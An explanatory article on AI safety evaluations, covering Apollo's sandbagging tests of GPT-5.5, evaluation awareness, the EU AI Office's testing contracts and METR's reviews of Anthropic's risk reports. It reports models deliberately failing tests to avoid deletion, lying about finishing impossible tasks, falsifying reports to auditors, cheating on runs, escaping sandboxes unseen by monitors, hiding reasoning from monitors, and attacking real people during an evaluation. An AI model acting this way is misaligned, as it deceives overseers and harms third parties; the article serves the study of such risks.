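A low score does not show whether a model could not answer or chose not to. Apollo therefore runs its sandbagging tests in two matched conditions. In one, the model learns that a high score might block its release or trigger unlearning, which is training that removes an ability. In the other, it has no such incentive to fail. If a model gets 90 of 100 questions right without the incentive and 45 with it, it evidently knows the answers to many of the questions it missed, so something about the incentive lowered its score.

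A model's reasoning can confirm that it failed a test deliberately. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a 2025 chemistry test in which OpenAI's o3 found a note stating that high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out all the correct answers but then submitted a failing set, though nobody had instructed it to preserve itself.

In one of the GPT-5.5 tests, the model had an incentive to score below 50%, and a score that low would be easy to notice. Subtler sandbagging would be much harder to detect, because with 100 questions per condition, chance alone often produces a gap of a few points between conditions.

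The incentive also has to matter to the model. A model with no preference about being retrained has no reason to fail, so its high score is weak evidence of what it would do to get something it did want. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* describes a scenario in which goals made a large difference. GPT-5 had to report measurements to an auditor who could shut the organisation down. It falsified them in 3.4% of runs when its instructions simply stated a goal, and in 21% when they added that nothing else mattered.

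### What Apollo found

OpenAI reports in its GPT-5.5 system card that the model scored 100% on Sandbagging QA both with and without the incentive to fail. On Strategic Deception Capability Sandbagging, the test with the 50% threshold, it scored 99.6% with the incentive. OpenAI does not give the score without the incentive, but it could be at most 0.4 points higher.

GPT-5.5 was the first OpenAI model in Apollo's testing that did not sandbag on any of these tasks. According to Apollo Research's summary page, *Scheming research*, o3, o4-mini and an early version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had all sandbagged in its evaluations. Tests of this kind can therefore detect sandbagging, so GPT-5.5's result is more meaningful than a pass on a test that no model had ever failed.

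Neither OpenAI nor Apollo's summary gives the number of samples. If the 99.6% is a simple share of correct answers, there must have been at least 223 answers, because one error in any smaller number would round to 99.5% or less. But several answers may come from the same run, so there may have been far fewer runs.

The signs of evaluation awareness are harder to interpret. On the test with the 50% threshold, 52% of samples with the incentive showed moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected an alignment test, meaning a test of whether it behaves as its developer intends, compared with 0% of samples without the incentive. In some samples, the model called it a "sandbagging/deception eval". The incentive itself probably made the model suspect a test, since people rarely tell a model in ordinary use that it will lose an ability if it does well.

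### Lying about an impossible task

Apollo also tested GPT-5.5 for covert action, which it defines as strategically misrepresenting, leaving out or concealing information that users or developers would consider important. In one test, Apollo gave models an impossible programming task. GPT-5.5 lied about completing it in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4 and 10% for GPT-5.3-Codex. GPT-5.5 did not act deceptively in any of the other covert-action tests.

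The model may behave well only when it suspects that its honesty is being tested, and a coding task doesn't look like such a test. GPT-5 rarely showed this suspicion on this task, which fits that explanation. A simpler explanation is that the model habitually overstates its work, which has little to do with scheming. The data don't settle which is right, but the 29% result shows that a model with a perfect score on sandbagging tests can still be dishonest on other tasks.

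The measured rate also depends on how lying is defined. When Apollo reanalysed its GPT-5 results with a stricter definition of deception, the rate on the impossible task fell from 57% to 2.1%. Rates from different reports are therefore hard to compare, though the three above come from the same report.

In Apollo's tests, GPT-5.5 was also more capable of sabotage than earlier models. It averaged 0.67 across the tasks, against 0.61 for the strongest earlier version, and beat people on every hard task for which Apollo had human results. Apollo nevertheless found no evidence that GPT-5.5 posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic harm from scheming than the comparison models.

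### What a clean record can rule out

A model that never sandbags in a test may still do so occasionally. Suppose it fails in a share *p* of runs. Its chance of getting through *n* independent runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the 95% upper bound on *p*, an evaluator sets this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = −3.0. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

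*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a model completes 300 runs without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is 1%. A model that failed more often than that would have less than a one in twenty chance of passing all 300. This may not be very reassuring for a widely used model, because a failure rate just under 1% could mean almost 10,000 failures in a million runs. Ruling out a rate above one in a million with the same confidence would take three million clean runs.

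The runs also have to be independent. Suppose an evaluator writes ten scenarios and runs each 30 times. If the model always makes the same choice in a given scenario, the evaluator has only ten independent observations, and the upper bound is about 26% instead of 1%. Evaluators are often tempted to repeat scenarios because it takes less work than writing new ones. AISI acknowledges that it tests only a limited number of scenarios for sabotage.

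Most importantly, the bound applies only to situations like those in the test. If the 223 or more answers in Apollo's test were independent and none was deliberately wrong, the upper bound on GPT-5.5's sandbagging rate would be about 1.3%, but only in Apollo's scenario, where the model often suspected that someone was checking for sandbagging.

### When a sandbagger would pass anyway

An invented example using Bayes' rule shows how much this suspicion can matter. Suppose an evaluator initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is a sandbagger and an 80% chance that it is always honest. A sandbagger underperforms half the time when it has something to gain, but behaves honestly whenever it recognises a test. The evaluator then sees 300 clean runs.

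An honest model was certain to produce this record. If *L* is the chance that a sandbagger would also have produced it, the evaluator should now believe that the model is a sandbagger with probability

0.2*L* / (0.2*L* + 0.8)

A sandbagger that never recognised the test would have had to behave well 300 times by luck, so *L* is practically zero and the evaluator can dismiss the worry. If the sandbagger was certain to recognise the test, *L* is 1 and the probability is still 20%, so the evaluator has learned nothing. The table shows the cases in between, assuming that a sandbagger recognises the test either in every run or in none.

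| Chance that a sandbagger recognises the test | Probability that the model is a sandbagger after 300 clean runs |
|---|---|
| 0% | practically 0% |
| 10% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 11% |
| 90% | 18% |
| 100% | 20% |

Another 3,000 clean runs would barely change these numbers, because a sandbagger that recognises the test will pass however often the evaluator repeats it.

Recognition that varies from run to run is much less of a problem. If a sandbagger independently recognised the test in 96% of runs, it would fail to recognise it in about 12 of 300 and sandbag in about six of those. The chance that it would sandbag in none of the 300 is only 0.2%. An evaluator can therefore learn a lot from a model that usually recognises tests, as long as it sometimes really fails to.

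Apollo's result looks fairly good by this standard. Nearly half the samples showed no clear sign of awareness, and GPT-5.5 must have answered almost all of those correctly, since it made almost no errors overall. If the model suspected nothing in those samples, this is good evidence that it was not sandbagging. But every sample in that condition included the incentive, so the model may have recognized the test every time and mentioned it only about half the time.

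### Reading the reasoning for signs of awareness

To measure awareness, evaluators need the text of a model's reasoning and a way to search it. Apollo used o3 to check GPT-5's reasoning for two kinds of awareness. Grader awareness meant reasoning about the environment's purpose and what it rewards. Alignment-evaluation awareness, a narrower category, meant reasoning that the environment tests honesty or ethics. One such passage was enough to count a sample as aware. Grader awareness appeared in 48% of samples and alignment-evaluation awareness in 14%.

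Apollo first reported that GPT-5 was less likely to deceive in samples where it showed awareness, which suggested that it behaved well because it noticed the test. With better instructions for the grader and the stricter definition of deception, this evidence mostly disappeared. Across all 3,110 samples there was still a slight negative correlation, but it came from differences between the test environments. An invented example shows how that can happen:

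| Environment | Aware samples | Deceptive among them | Unaware samples | Deceptive among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical dilemma | 500 | 5 (1%) | 500 | 5 (1%) |
| Coding task | 100 | 20 (20%) | 900 | 180 (20%) |
| Both together | 600 | 25 (4%) | 1,400 | 185 (13%) |

Within each environment, awareness makes no difference. Aware samples look three times as honest in the combined figures only because most of them come from the environment where the model rarely deceives. In one of Apollo's real environments, awareness was correlated with more deception, because the model reasoned more about the ethical conflict when it was about to break a rule.

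Apollo Research still could not rule out that GPT-5 behaves better in tests than elsewhere. If the model recognised a test without writing that down, the sample would count as unaware, and comparing aware with unaware samples would show no effect.

There is evidence that models sometimes recognize an evaluation without saying so. O'Brien cites tests by the UK institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Someone who counted only the disclosures would have concluded that awareness was falling. Across all of Apollo's tests of OpenAI's models, the share of samples in which the model wrote that it might be in a test rose from 11.7% for GPT-5.3-Codex to 17.3% for GPT-5.4 and 22.1% for GPT-5.5. This increase is hard to interpret for the same reason, since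 the models may have become more suspicious or just more likely to write it down.

Anthropic has tried to get around this by examining a model's internal activity as well as its text. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how it did this for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript of the company's behavioural audit, and a judge scored how strongly the internal readouts linked the model's awareness of a test to a choice it made. The score was at least 6 out of 10 in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5.

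cheema objects that this leaves out the most useful information, namely which way the awareness pushed the model's choices and how far. The objection is fair. If awareness stopped the model from stealing a password in 43% of transcripts, the audit would be nearly worthless as a guide to its real behaviour, but if it only made the model's replies more formal, it would hardly matter.

### A model that almost always wonders

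By late 2026, AISI had tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 and found that it considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

If an evaluator trusted only runs without such thoughts, 12 of 300 runs would remain. Even if none of those 12 showed a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 22%.

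However, a model that considers whether it is being tested may not believe that it is. A cautious model might also wonder about this during ordinary work, in which case its behaviour in tests could be quite representative. An evaluator would so need to know how often the model has the same thought in real use. A rate of 96% in tests and 95% in real use would be much less worrying than 50% in tests and none in real use.

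Models can also misjudge the situation they are in. Forkast reports that in one of Apollo's sandbagging tests, GPT-5.6 tried to work out what the test measured and was completely wrong in about 70% of samples. Such mistakes can be dangerous. During a hacking evaluation at AISI in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to pressure a developer into approving malicious code.

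*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers.

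They recommend that evaluators give significant weight to bad behaviour even when the model thinks it is in a simulation. This is sensible, because a model that excuses an attack this way in a test might use the same excuse in real life. Good behaviour deserves less weight when the model suspects a test, since a sandbagging model would also behave well then. Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because they recognised the evaluation.

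### Making tests more realistic

The obvious remedy is to make tests harder to recognise. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) advises giving test environments realistic data and tool responses, because inconsistencies can reveal the test. This will help where a model would otherwise notice an implausible company name or an empty inbox.

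Realism helps less in sandbagging tests, because the test needs to give the model an incentive to underperform, and that incentive is the main clue that it is being tested. An evaluator could bury the note about unlearning in a long policy document, but the model might then overlook it, and a high score wouldn't show that the model had chosen not to underperform. More realism can also bring more risk. Mythos 5 could reach a real developer, which would have been impossible with a simulated inbox.

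Evaluators can instead vary a model's awareness that it is being tested and measure how its behaviour changes. Apollo has proposed comparing versions of a test that are easier or harder to recognise as tests, or adding and suppressing thoughts about evaluation in the model's reasoning. If the model behaves equally well in all versions, its awareness matters less. These comparisons would measure the effect that cheema wants Anthropic to report, but a model might recognise even the least obvious test, and editing its thoughts could change its behaviour in other ways.

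Training may also make the problem worse. In a July 2026 paper, Apollo Research found that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores, increases reward-seeking, where the model does whatever it thinks the grader wants. Such a model would probably pass a sandbagging test that it recognised, however it behaved elsewhere.

### Keeping reasoning readable

O'Brien wants policymakers to set minimum standards for how well outsiders can monitor a model's reasoning. Without access to that reasoning, Apollo would have reported near-perfect scores and had no reason to doubt them.

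But readable text is of limited use if the important thinking happens elsewhere. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report for AISI that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected. According to the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. Earlier models could only solve problems that would take about six minutes. The site also reports that recent models are better at leaving a topic out of their reasoning when instructed to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words, and that OpenAI found its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching.

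AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour takes a lot of reasoning. But sandbagging on a short question takes very little, because a model that knows the answer only has to pick a different one.

### Evidence from actual use

Evaluators can also test a model on real users' requests. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI took users' conversations with GPT-5.4, removed identifying details, and had the new model rewrite the last reply. Software then labelled problems in the new replies. The requests contained none of the artificial details that let a model recognize a test, and a developer can collect far more of them than an evaluator could write.

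OpenAI did the same with records of coding work inside the company. GPT-5.5 appeared slightly more misaligned than its predecessor in most categories, but OpenAI found no evidence of severe misalignment in either model. These results are less flattering than Apollo's on sandbagging, which is some reason to take them seriously.

OpenAI acknowledges that the method is limited because usage changes over time and the full range of settings in which people use the model is hard to reconstruct. Rewriting one reply also cannot show what the model would have done if it had carried out a long task itself.

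After release, a developer can watch the model itself, but how much it catches depends on its monitors. AISI asked models to break out of simulated sandboxes, isolated environments that restrict what a model can do, while a monitor checked their actions without reading their reasoning. In the least protected sandbox, a pre-release Mythos 5.2 without its usual safeguards escaped unnoticed in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs.

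Sandbagging is even harder to detect in real use than an escape. When a model does mediocre work for a customer, there is usually no matched condition that shows how well it does the same job when it has nothing to gain from failing.

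## Testing for a regulator: the European Commission's contracts

In the cases described so far, the developer decided who could test its model and what to do about the results. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the legal power to demand access to a general-purpose model, test it and act on what it finds. The Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act for such models, does this work. The office is small, with 40 of its 140 staff working on AI safety in the months before the powers took effect, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The Commission therefore hires contractors, and EquiStamp works for one of them.

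### Six lots for €9 million

In 2025 the Commission opened a tender called "Technical Assistance for AI Safety". *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*, from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, puts the total at €9,080,000. BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025) lists the deadline as 25 August 2025 and the source of funding as the Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund for digital technology.

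Five of the six lots each cover one systemic risk, a risk large enough to matter for the EU as a whole. In its notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, the European Commission asks for much the same services in all five. Contractors hold workshops to model the risk, write new tests that stay private to the Commission, adapt public ones, and produce a standard procedure and template for reporting results. They also brief the office regularly, and it can order larger studies. The sixth lot pays for software, cloud computing and methods for testing agents.

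Some of the winners have announced their contracts. FAR.AI leads the first lot, and the consultancy Technopolis Group has the fifth, which covers sociotechnical risks such as discrimination and threats to free speech. Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office* (2026) reports that the project began in January 2026 and runs to the end of 2028. Technopolis is now building tests for rules it helped the AI Office prepare, the code of practice for general-purpose AI.

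| Lot | Subject | Budget | Known contractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | €1.8 million | FAR.AI (lead), SecureBio, SaferAI; subcontractors GovAI, Nemesys Insights, EquiStamp |
| 2 | Cyber offence | €2 million | — |
| 3 | Loss of control | €1.8 million | METR, probably |
| 4 | Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million | FAR.AI, as a subcontractor |
| 5 | Sociotechnical risks | €1.2 million | Technopolis Group, TNO, Algorithm Audit, Wik-Consult, Spark |
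| 6 | Tools for testing agents | €1.08 million | — |

These budgets are small for three years of work, so the contractors will probably have to rely heavily on existing tests. At the prices Canal quoted for unpublished software flaws, buying 40 of them for a private hacking test would use up at least most of Lot 2, not counting the cost of writing the tasks. Timing people on 30 very long tasks would take 7,200 hours of human work, which would cost €720,000 at an assumed €100 an hour, or 40% of Lot 3.

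### Lot 1: from a risk model to a report

Lot 1 covers the use of AI to help make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* lists each consortium member's expertise but does not specify who does which task.

The first step is a risk model, an account of how someone could use AI to cause harm and where the AI would make a difference. FAR.AI organises workshops on this with the AI Office. SaferAI specialises in risk modelling, GovAI in threat modelling, and Nemesys Insights in weapons. The group uses the risk model to derive scenarios and thresholds, the levels of risk at which the Commission should start to worry.

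An invented example shows how a threshold can become a test score. Suppose the experts divide an attack into four stages and judge that an untrained person has a 10% chance of getting through each one. The chance of completing all four is 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. They decide that no model should raise this more than tenfold. If models help at only two of the stages, and equally at both, the chance of success at each of those two can rise by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. The threshold for a test of either stage is therefore a success rate of 32%.

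Testers could then run an uplift study, which compares people who have a model's help with people who don't. Suppose 16 of 50 untrained people using the model complete a harmless stand-in for one of the stages. That is a 32% success rate, with a 95% confidence interval of about 21% to 46%. If the same range holds for the other stage, the model may have multiplied the overall chance of a successful attack by between 4 and 21. A regulator would struggle to defend either a ban or a decision to do nothing on that evidence.

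The threshold also depends on the first guess of 10%, which nobody can check by experiment. If the true figure for the two stages were 20%, a score of 32% would mean the model had raised the overall chance by a factor of only about 2.6, however precisely the test measured that score.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, does much of the testing. SecureBio (2026) describes four jobs: supplying ready-made tests such as its Virology Capabilities Test, writing new ones for scenarios that these miss, checking quality and running human baselines, and building the software for biological evaluations. Ready-made tests save money and allow comparisons with older models, but developers have had longer to become familiar with them. FAR.AI itself specialises in red-teaming, in which testers attack a model's safeguards.

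EquiStamp's part is "evaluation engineering", a term FAR.AI does not explain. Judging by EquiStamp's other work, it most likely means building the software to run a test that a specialist has described, including the task environment, the connection to the model, the scoring script and the logs. A biologist who can recognize a dangerous answer may not know how to prevent a server crash from being scored as a safe one. EquiStamp's work may overlap with SecureBio's, since both involve building software.

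The testers report to the AI Office in a standard form. FAR.AI leads the consortium and is responsible for its work, and EquiStamp would normally answer to FAR.AI. The AI Office shares responsibility for the thresholds because it helps set them, and only the Commission can decide what to do about a model that crosses one.

### What became of EquiStamp's own bid

In its autumn 2025 funding request, EquiStamp described a much larger role, as the lead applicant for a consortium of METR, Epoch AI, Transluce, Arcadia Impact, CARMA, Apart Research and BERI, which all work on AI safety or support such work. None of these groups belongs to the Lot 1 consortium, so this must have been a separate bid. The two accounts are consistent, since a firm can lead one bid and be a subcontractor in another.

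EquiStamp did not name the lot. It said that without the $400,000 it would struggle to staff Commission contracts as quickly as it wanted from January 2025. It almost certainly meant 2026, since bids were not due until August 2025. The statement suggests that EquiStamp expected to win, but does not establish that it won.

The best evidence comes from METR, which says on its "About" page that a small part of its income comes from a technical assistance contract with the AI Office on assessing loss-of-control risks. Lot 3 covers those risks, and METR's wording matches the tender's title, so the contract very probably belongs to that lot. METR was also a member of EquiStamp's consortium. The simplest explanation is that the consortium bid for Lot 3 and won, perhaps with EquiStamp still in charge. But METR does not name the lead contractor and could have joined a rival bid as well, so the outcome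 of EquiStamp's bid is unconfirmed.

### What the Commission can do with a result

The Commission can demand information from a developer and evaluate a model itself, to check whether the developer is complying with the Act or to investigate a systemic risk. An alert from the Scientific Panel, a body of 60 independent experts that advises the AI Office, can prompt the Commission to act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, a simple majority of the panel can issue an alert.

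*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets out the detailed rules. The European Commission can ask for a model's source code and its weights, the numbers set by training that make the model work. It can also ask to inspect and change the system's state while the model runs, and to have every level of access that the developer's employees have. The developer must not impose technical limits that seriously impede the evaluation.

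Anyone who tests a model through the developer's servers normally shows the developer the questions, which may soon appear in training data. To reduce this risk for the private tests in the tender, the Commission can order the developer to switch off logging, but it still has to trust the developer to obey. Running the weights on the Commission's own computers would be safer but would need a great deal of computing power.

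If the Commission finds a problem, it can require the developer to comply with its obligations, reduce the risk or restrict the model's availability. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is initial evidence of a breach and a risk of serious damage. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, or 66 times the value of the whole tender.

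The Act requires a company that develops one of the most powerful models to assess and reduce the model's risks. A high score on a dangerous-capability test is not in itself an offence. If a test showed that a model gives substantial help with a biological attack, the Commission would still need evidence that the developer should have known this, or knew and did too little about it, before it could fine the developer for neglecting its duty.

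The developer can contest the evidence. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The regulation also gives a few outside lawyers and technical experts hired by the company access to the unredacted file under strict terms. Those experts would have strong reason to look for the kinds of fault that Zhu and colleagues found in CVE-Bench, and a scoring error could cause the case to fail. Few test builders face such hostile scrutiny, and the prospect of it should make them more careful.

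This scrutiny may conflict with keeping the tests private. The right of access does not cover the Commission's confidential information and internal documents, so the Commission might try to withhold the test questions. The company could then object that it cannot answer a charge based on a test its experts have never seen. The regulation has no explicit rule on test questions.

### Contractors with two kinds of client

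When a regulator orders an evaluation, a company cannot refuse access because it dislikes the evaluator or leave a difficult test out of the contract, as it could in earlier evaluations. But evaluators still depend on the developer's cooperation. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, OpenAI supplied a guide to its harness and answered questions. A company threatened with a fine may do only what the order requires, and testers who set up an unfamiliar system badly will underestimate the model.

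The public may also learn less. The tender notice doesn't list a public report among the services, and outside experts whom the Commission appoints have to keep sensitive information confidential, so people might never find out when a test finds no problems.

Independence remains difficult because some contractors also work with AI companies. METR takes no money from these companies, but it uses significant amounts of free tokens from them. It also tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement with OpenAI, and one of its teams has been working inside Anthropic since October. These ties do not automatically disqualify METR. When the Commission appoints an independent expert to evaluate a model, it must consider any shared ownership, staff or resources, and any contracts with developers over at least the previous 12 months. The developer can also object to the choice.

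Weighing each case is probably a better rule for now than banning such ties completely. A ban would be simpler, but it would exclude many of the few hundred people who know how to do this work. However, the regulation's articles on independent experts cover only the expert whom the Commission appoints, not subcontractors. A firm like EquiStamp might therefore write the scoring script for a test that determines whether a model stays on the market, without any formal scrutiny of its other clients. The Commission could close this gap by asking the appointed expert to declare its subcontractors' interests as well.

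The AI Office is still working out what to expect of evaluators. In the European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November 2026, it invited experts to a January workshop on embedded evaluators. The workshop's questions include whether a regulator should grade evaluators and whether individuals should have to rotate or wait before changing sides.

### The first cases: OpenAI and Anthropic

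The Commission first used its new powers in late August, when it demanded information from leading developers about security and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over break-ins during tests that summer. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained access to three other organisations.

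Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. The Commission is therefore asking developers about their outside testing as well as paying for its own.

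As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had not announced formal proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that proceedings could open that month or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

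The main legal obstacle is an exemption for research. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced by SpringLex (2024), excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Some lawyers argue that the Act therefore doesn't cover either incident, because both happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources disagree, saying the break-ins could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Whether the exemption applies may depend largely on which models were involved, since it ends once a developer puts a model on the market.

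If the lawyers are right, the Commission could demand employee-level access to a model on the day of its release but have little power over it in the months before, when the company may already be using it internally.

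## Reviews of developers' records: Anthropic's risk reports and the Hugging Face incident

Outsiders can learn about those months from the developer's own records. A test shows only what a model does in situations the evaluator thought of, not what the training rewarded, how much of the model's work the company's monitors check, or what went wrong while staff were using it. METR spent much of 2026 reading such records, though the developers decided which ones it saw.

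### Checking the case for Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic publishes risk reports, in which it argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR has reviewed these reports since a trial run on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers that trial run.

Anthropic's February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 is about sabotage, meaning autonomous actions by a model that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic considered eight ways this could happen. For example, a model might deliberately do poor safety research, hide weaknesses in code to help a later model, or copy itself outside the company. Anthropic concluded that the risk was "very low but not negligible".

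For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic gave METR the full report, including five passages removed from the public version. It also shared a draft review by its own stress-testing team and answered more than two dozen questions. METR found the redactions reasonable and said they had little influence on its conclusions. Anthropic's answers probably mattered more, since they led METR to drop or soften several objections.

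METR reviewed the argument claim by claim, checking whether Anthropic had presented the evidence clearly, whether the reasoning supported the claim, and whether METR agreed with it. It graded its objections as minor, significant or critical, and a critical objection would have made it reject the main conclusion. METR raised no critical objections. Anthropic then revised its report, and METR reviewed the new version in March.

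| Anthropic's claim | METR's view, February version | METR's view, March version | Significant problems with the reasoning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The risk of a catastrophe through sabotage is very low but not negligible | Agree | Agree | Yes, in both |
| Anthropic's training is unlikely to produce dangerous, coherent goals | Mostly agree | Agree | Only in February |
| Anthropic's assessment found no evidence of such goals | Agree | Agree | No |
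| The model is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment | Uncertain | Uncertain | Yes, in both |
| Limits on the model's abilities make ambitious sabotage very difficult | Agree | Agree | Yes, in both |

METR thought Anthropic had argued badly for its claim, but agreed with it because METR had run its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the public had been using the model for weeks without a major incident. METR said it would have been less confident without those weeks of public use. That evidence is not available when a company decides to release a model.

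The row marked "uncertain" matters most. Finding no evidence of dangerous goals is reassuring only if the model could not have hidden them, and METR suspected that Opus 4.6 could tell that many of Anthropic's scenarios were artificial. METR also doubted how much the assessment would catch, because it knew of other misbehaviour. For instance, while measuring time horizons, it found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, against five for Opus 4.5, although it used different software and checks for the two models. Because of these doubts, METR only "mostly" agreed with Anthropic about three of the eight routes to catastrophe.

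METR's other main objection was that Anthropic had little evidence of what the model could not do. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom believed that better tooling could turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. But five of them had first answered that this was likely or already possible, and changed their minds only after a follow-up. METR worried that the follow-up had put pressure on them. Also, if a company questions only the people who said yes, any mistakes it corrects can only lower the number of yes answers.

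### What the correspondence revealed

METR learned some things that it could not have learned by testing the model. Anthropic had scanned its reinforcement learning tasks for any that might encourage the model to seek power. It told METR privately that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks and that staff had checked those by hand. It also disclosed faults in its experiments with SHADE-Arena, a test of whether a model can carry out a suspicious side task unnoticed. The model had probably done worse than Anthropic reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried about Anthropic's other experiments.

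METR also recommended that Anthropic expand its monitoring of Claude Code, its coding agent, from 10% of use to nearly all of it. Monitoring only 10% can easily miss rare misbehaviour. If the monitor checks one session in ten at random, a model that misbehaves in *k* sessions escapes every check with probability 0.9ᵏ, which is 53% for six sessions. The model would have to misbehave in 22 sessions for the monitor to have a 90% chance of checking at least one of them, and the monitor might still not detect the misbehaviour.

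Anthropic's revision resolved two significant objections and six minor ones. For example, Anthropic first based its argument about training on the dangers of reinforcement learning, and METR pointed out that misalignment could also arise in other stages of training. METR (2026) recommends reading its review of the February version, which covers the report as METR first received it. Someone who saw only the improved report and the milder review would underestimate how much had been wrong.

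Anthropic had a general right to veto publication of METR's review, but it asked for only one change, to a passage that revealed too much about how it had trained the model.

### Is AI speeding up Anthropic's research?

Anthropic's broader Risk Report of February 2026 also covered the danger that AI will automate research. METR reviewed that section in May and was harsher about it. Even after updating its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) in anticipation of Anthropic's corrections, METR did not think Anthropic had adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low.

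Anthropic published the next Risk Report in August. According to the rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed that one of the classifiers guarding against chemical and biological misuse had a gap that went unnoticed for eleven months. In the list of limitations in its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic concedes that its models may have stronger covert abilities, and may recognise evaluations more often, than it believes. METR had raised both points in March.

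METR reviewed the August report in two parts, with very different access for each. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the report, and they called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto or redact the review and did neither. A reviewer who has only the developer's argument can find gaps in its logic but cannot discover that an experiment went wrong.

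The second part came out in November. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared a private version of the report and a large amount of other unpublished data. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, which the company sets below the point of serious danger.

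The disagreement was probably about how close AI had come to doubling the speed of Anthropic's research. Brinsa reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that in the public version, Anthropic described AI as making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company's central estimate was just below two. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been a more informative description. Both of Anthropic's statements may be true, but someone who read only the public one would have thought the question more settled than it was.

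Nobody can measure the pace of research precisely enough to distinguish a factor of 1.97 from 2. METR tried to measure it over eleven weeks between August and October. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR reviewed the internal scores of released and unreleased models, along with data on computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 people. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. But the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. If the threshold is a factor of two, the choice of method may determine whether Anthropic has crossed it.

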